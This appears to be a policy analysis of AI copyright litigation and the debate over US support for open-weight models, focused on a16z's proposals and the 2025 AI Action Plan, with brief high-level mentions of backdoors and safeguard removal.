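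Judge Stephanos Bibas found that two of the four fair use factors favored Ross: the nature of the original work, because the headnotes were not very creative, and the amount taken, because Ross did not show them to its users. But Ross had used the headnotes to build a competitor, so the purpose of the use and its effect on the market weighed against it, and those two factors decided the case.

The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026, in the first decision on AI training by a US appeals court. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the ruling covered 2,243 headnotes and that Ross had shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. The case supports a16z's warning that copyright suits can kill a startup that challenges an incumbent, but it is an awkward example for the firm because the courts ruled against the startup.

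Commentators disagree about how far the decision reaches. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the copyright owners' view. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. A chatbot that can draft a letter or translate a poem differs more from a newspaper than Ross's tool did from Westlaw.

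Two judges in California ruled on generative models in June 2025. One of them, William Alsup, found in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, and "spectacularly" transformative. He treated Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books separately and, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025), did not find it to be fair use. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026, and calls the sum a benchmark for training on unlicensed material. That is misleading, because Anthropic had won on training and faced damages over the pirated copies. Developers therefore have reason to buy the books, which costs far less than $1.5 billion but is still easier for a large company than a small one.

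In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found training highly transformative and ruled for Meta. In both cases the books were creative works, which favoured the authors, but the judges accepted the amount of copying because training required complete books. The main issue was then the effect on the market, on which the judges disagreed. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because a model can flood a market in a way no schoolchild can. He suggested that such a flood might count as harm even if no output copied any book, a theory now called market dilution. Meta won because the authors had offered no real evidence of such harm.

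The Copyright Office had endorsed the same theory in a report the month before. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026), the report found that some training uses may qualify as fair use while others may not.

Market dilution is probably the most serious legal threat to the right to learn, because it would apply even to a developer that bought every book and never reproduced a sentence. Its supporters can argue that copyright exists to encourage people to write, and that fewer will do so if machines take their readers. Opponents can reply that copyright has never protected authors from competition as such. A novelist cannot sue a rival who learned the genre from her books. The Authors Alliance fears that courts would extend the theory to human authors too, and warned in its brief that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology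 that prompted it" (quoted in Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

### The administration takes a side

The Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention copyright, but in a speech the same day, President Trump said that paying for every work a model learns from was "not doable". Officials then said that the courts should decide. In its March 2026 framework, the White House said it believes training is lawful but again left the question to the courts. A year after a16z asked for clarification, the president agreed with the firm, but the administration had issued no document that changed anyone's legal position.

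The Justice Department went further on September 1, 2026, when it filed a statement of interest (United States, 2026) in the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. The government may file such a brief in a case to which it is not a party. According to *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*, a newsletter post by ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026), the department called training on written works "exceedingly transformative" and the theory of market dilution "deeply flawed". The department also adopted the argument about competition, warning that only the largest technology companies might be able to pay for licences. It described the fees as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies".

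Both sides cite a 2023 Supreme Court decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of Prince. The Copyright Alliance says the decision undermines the older fair use cases that developers rely on. The Justice Department reads it as requiring courts to judge each use separately, so that a chatbot's infringing answers would not count against the training. If the judge accepts that reading, publishers could still sue over particular answers but would find it much harder to challenge training.

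This filing is the closest the government has come to the clarification a16z wanted, though it may not reflect settled policy across the administration. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it surprised key agencies. Sag, who agrees with most of the filing, notes that the judge "is still free to ignore it".

The judge, Sidney Stein, accepted 56 briefs from outsiders on November 6 and had not ruled by late November. Sag (2026) writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's decision will be the first on training from a court in the Second Circuit, which includes New York, and the first anywhere on the claims of news publishers. The Third Circuit's ruling and the two from California do not bind Stein.

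He could also divide the question in a way that neither side wants. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file in support of neither party. It thinks that OpenAI's training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not. Perault agrees that displaying substantial text from an article may need a licence, but he would protect a user's right to have a page summarized. If a publisher depends on visits to its site, though, a good summary may harm it as much as a copy would.

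## Should government back openly released models?

a16z's March 2025 summary had little to say about open-source models beyond asking the government to keep supporting them. The firm gave its reasons at length in April 2026, by which time the White House had already endorsed open models in the Action Plan. Its remaining opponents worry about what happens after a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, though even they mostly accept the release of less capable ones.

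### a16z's case

Suppose a hospital wants software that summarizes patients' records. With a closed model, it usually has to send the records to the company that runs the model and pay for every request. With an open-weight model, the hospital can keep the records on its own servers, adapt the model to its own forms, and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt. A startup gets the same benefits without paying to train a leading model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence.

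Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, cite research estimating that a switch from closed to open models would have cut average prices by over 70% in 2025 and saved consumers $25 billion. They also see a geopolitical benefit, because developers around the world build on open models and the country that supplies those models can influence the industry's "incentives and norms". That country is currently China. They report that 80% of developers who build with open tools use Chinese ones, and that Alibaba's Qwen models passed 700 million downloads on the website Hugging Face in January 2026.

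These figures show that Chinese models are popular, but not how much influence China gains from them. The Institute for Progress (2025), whose submission also favoured open models, pointed out that most users can switch models very easily. It expected governments and operators of critical infrastructure to switch less readily, because they choose suppliers slowly. It therefore advised the government to make American models more reliable, for instance by offering prizes for open models that perform dependably in real use.

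### Open weights and open source

a16z also argues that outsiders can inspect open models for flaws, as they inspect open-source software. The comparison is only partly right. A programmer can read source code and look for the line that causes a fault, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. The Institute for Progress warned that there is no reliable method for finding a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that someone has planted) in an open model.

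The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the definition of open-source software, has a definition of open-source AI that requires more than publishing weights. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. The developer must publish the parameters, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". Developers may withhold data they cannot share, but they must describe it. Most models called open source don't meet this standard. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge the dispute in a footnote and use "open" for the whole range.

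Researchers who have only a model's weights can test it thoroughly and study its internal workings, which a company's public interface seldom permits. But they need information about the training data to learn whether it included skewed medical records or pirated books. Developers have a good reason to withhold that information while copyright owners are suing them, so the transparency a16z hopes for depends partly on how the fair use cases end.

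### The National AI Competitiveness Institute

The firm's most concrete proposal is a public institute within the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure* (Perault, 2025) proposes that the institute provide computing power to startups, researchers and government agencies, and help young companies measure how well their models perform. It would also open up data from federally funded research, much of which is behind paywalls or in formats that are hard to use. Ramaswamy and colleagues compare the institute to the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where Marc Andreessen, as a student, helped write the early web browser Mosaic.

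In December 2025 Andreessen Horowitz proposed that the computing cluster have about 10,000 advanced GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. If 500 teams shared them equally, each would have 20, which would be useful for experiments and for adapting existing models but too few to produce an American rival to Qwen. Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models* similarly warns that spreading academic computing across every university leaves too little in any one place to train a model. The institute would have to choose between giving many teams a little computing power and giving a few teams enough to build something large.

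### What safety groups object to

When a closed model is found to help criminals, the company that runs it can suspend their accounts, fix the fault for every user or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this. Hosting sites can take the files down, but copies remain elsewhere. Other people can remove the safeguards with further training, and the developer cannot see what anyone does with the modified model.

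Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it. Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models, produced the framework together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the misuse of open-weight models as "a shared international interest", because the risks cross borders once the weights are released.

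a16z accepts many of these facts. Ramaswamy and Perault write that open developers have limited ability to monitor or control what others do with their models. They conclude that the law should not hold these developers liable for misuse, or demand things they cannot do, such as revoking a licence. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) points the other way: if nobody can control a model after its release, the government should control the release. The institute, a think tank that focuses on advanced AI, proposed export controls on a small category of models that might, for example, help terrorists build a biological weapon. It wanted no "open-source exception", which a16z wants to keep.

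For most models a16z has the better argument, since the harm they can do is modest and courts can deal with the people who do it. The argument is much weaker for a model that could help to start a pandemic, and safety groups have mostly confined their demands to such models. Ramaswamy and Perault recall that the Future of Life Institute once called open models a "significant risk to society". In its 2025 submission, though, the institute wrote that "not all models are dangerous" and proposed that an expert body such as NIST decide which ones to control. The Institute for Progress proposed withholding only models with capabilities that strongly favour attackers in fields like cybersecurity and biotechnology. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, made 26 recommendations to the White House, none of them about open weights.

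Tse and colleagues would require more testing for more capable models. An open model that exceeded the best closed ones would need an outside audit and the most intensive testing, while one well behind them would need only simple checks. Developers could also release a model in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* also proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

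### The reply from marginal risk

Defenders of open models say that critics should count only the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with search engines, closed models and earlier open ones. Researchers call this marginal risk. For example, if a model explains how to pick a lock no better than a library book does, releasing the model adds almost no risk.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, took this approach in a July 2024 report and concluded that the government should monitor open models without restricting them. Stanford HAI (2025), the university's AI policy and research institute, cited that report and a 2024 paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues in its submission. The institute argued that broad restrictions would isolate American developers, do little to slow Chinese ones,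 and leave the world more dependent on Chinese models. It supported "targeted safeguards" against misuse.

Marginal risk is the right measure, but it depends on what a new open model is compared with. The model may add little to what a closed model can do but a lot to what the last open model could do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases in risk accumulate. If each of ten releases raises the risk of some kind of attack by 5% over the previous level, each might look acceptable, but together they raise the risk by 63%.

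There isn't much good evidence on either side. According to Tse and colleagues, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. OpenAI ran one useful test on the open-weight models it released in August 2025, its first since 2019. It trained versions of them for harmful purposes, to see how dangerous an attacker could make them, and reported that these versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. That is reassuring about those models. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will probably reach an open one soon afterwards.

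### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

The most promising safeguard for open models is to remove dangerous material from the data before training, which leaves much less for anyone to recover. A developer can also teach a finished model to refuse certain questions, but the model still has the knowledge, and someone may recover it.

Researchers have tested this by trying to retrain filtered models for harmful purposes and comparing them with models given defences after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which filtering was 10 times more effective at preventing such retraining. The report cautions that filtering may also remove beneficial abilities, while Tse and colleagues describe studies that found no loss of performance on unrelated tasks. Both can be true, because a model trained without virology texts may still draft contracts well but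 be less useful to a virologist. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that a user supplies, and filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

Cybersecurity is probably a harder case than biology. Hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, and developers want their models to keep those skills. Dangerous knowledge about pathogens is easier to separate from everyday uses.

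Filtering also helps only if the developers of the strongest open models do it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that Chinese companies have become particularly important among these developers. Restrictions on American developers wouldn't bind those companies, which supports Stanford's argument. It is also a reason to spend more on defence, since Washington can't recall a Chinese model after its release.

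### What the Action Plan offered

In the Action Plan, the White House left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and promised a "supportive environment" for open ones. This was more than a16z's summary had asked for, and it ruled out the Future of Life Institute's controls on release. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support unexpected because some officials worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge. Many other respondents had sought support too. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) found that both companies and research bodies praised open-source AI in their comments.

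a16z wanted a public institute to supply computing power, but the White House plan recommended a better financial market for it. Companies that need a lot of computing power often have to sign long contracts with the largest cloud providers. The plan would encourage spot and forward markets, like those for oil or grain, so that a startup could buy computing power for just a few weeks. This would help startups that have money but can't commit to a long contract, though it would do little for university laboratories that can't afford the chips.

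The closest match to a16z's proposed institute is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a National Science Foundation pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. The plan recommends bringing in more resources from technology companies and building a "lean and sustainable" operation to follow the pilot. a16z's institute would have served startups as well as researchers. Stanford HAI had asked for full funding of the NAIRR, and the Institute for Progress wanted it to host American open models free or at a subsidised price. However, the plan's section on open models commits no money and does not mention hosting.

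Two other measures in the plan match a16z's requests less closely. The NTIA would bring people together to promote open models among small and medium-sized businesses. a16z's summary had not requested this, though more customers would help the companies it invests in. A new research strategy would guide federal spending on AI, but the plan does not reserve any of that money for open models. a16z asked for such funding in December 2025.

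FedScoop's *Open-source AI could provide 'geostrategic value,' Trump AI plan says* (2025) noted that the plan also doesn't address agencies' own use of open models. The AI Alliance had asked the administration to make this a priority. a16z took up the issue in 2026, arguing that government contracts could influence the market. In the a16z podcast *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) still described the plan as putting open source "at the center". That overstates the importance of the open-source section, which has five recommendations and no budget.

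### What safety advocates received

Safety advocates also welcomed parts of the plan. The White House recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, work with developers to evaluate the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation had asked the government to give the same office a stronger role. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the evaluations but noted that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

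The plan also recommended a programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (the study of how models produce their answers), control and resistance to attack. The Institute for Progress had proposed a far bigger effort, comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project. The plan would also require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and would enforce this rather than rely on "voluntary attestation". These checks protect against misuse of both open and closed models, because an attacker still needs the physical material.

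The evaluations suit open models less well than closed ones. A bad result can lead a company to fix or withdraw a closed model, but for an open model the result has to arrive before release to have the same effect. The plan does not require developers to wait for a test or specify what should happen if a model does badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation had suggested using federal contracts to require safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. The plan recommends a condition on contracts for large language models, but that condition concerns "top-down ideological bias".

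### Have American open models caught up?

In April 2026 a16z's institute was still a proposal. Ramaswamy and Perault praised the administration mostly for its public statements and gave only small examples of federal action. The National Science Foundation had joined Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI in funding models for science. The General Services Administration had told its teams to write new custom code in public, which concerns the agency's own software more than AI models. Some states had gone further on shared computing. Florida already ran a large cluster for its state university, and New York was building one for its research institutions.

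In April, Ramaswamy and Perault wrote that China was still leading in open-source development, even if the best closed systems were American. They cited a study by a16z and OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, in which Chinese open models accounted for as much as 30% of all AI usage in some weeks of 2025.

a16z puts some of the blame on American policymakers, whose early talk of licences and bans "likely cast a shadow" over open development. It may have discouraged some developers. But the proposals failed, and Meta went on publishing its Llama models while legislators debated them. Money is probably a bigger reason. The companies with the best American models sell access to them, and a company that publishes a model it spent hundreds of millions of dollars on lets its competitors sell it too. Encouragement from the White House doesn't change that calculation,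 though large prizes or government contracts might.
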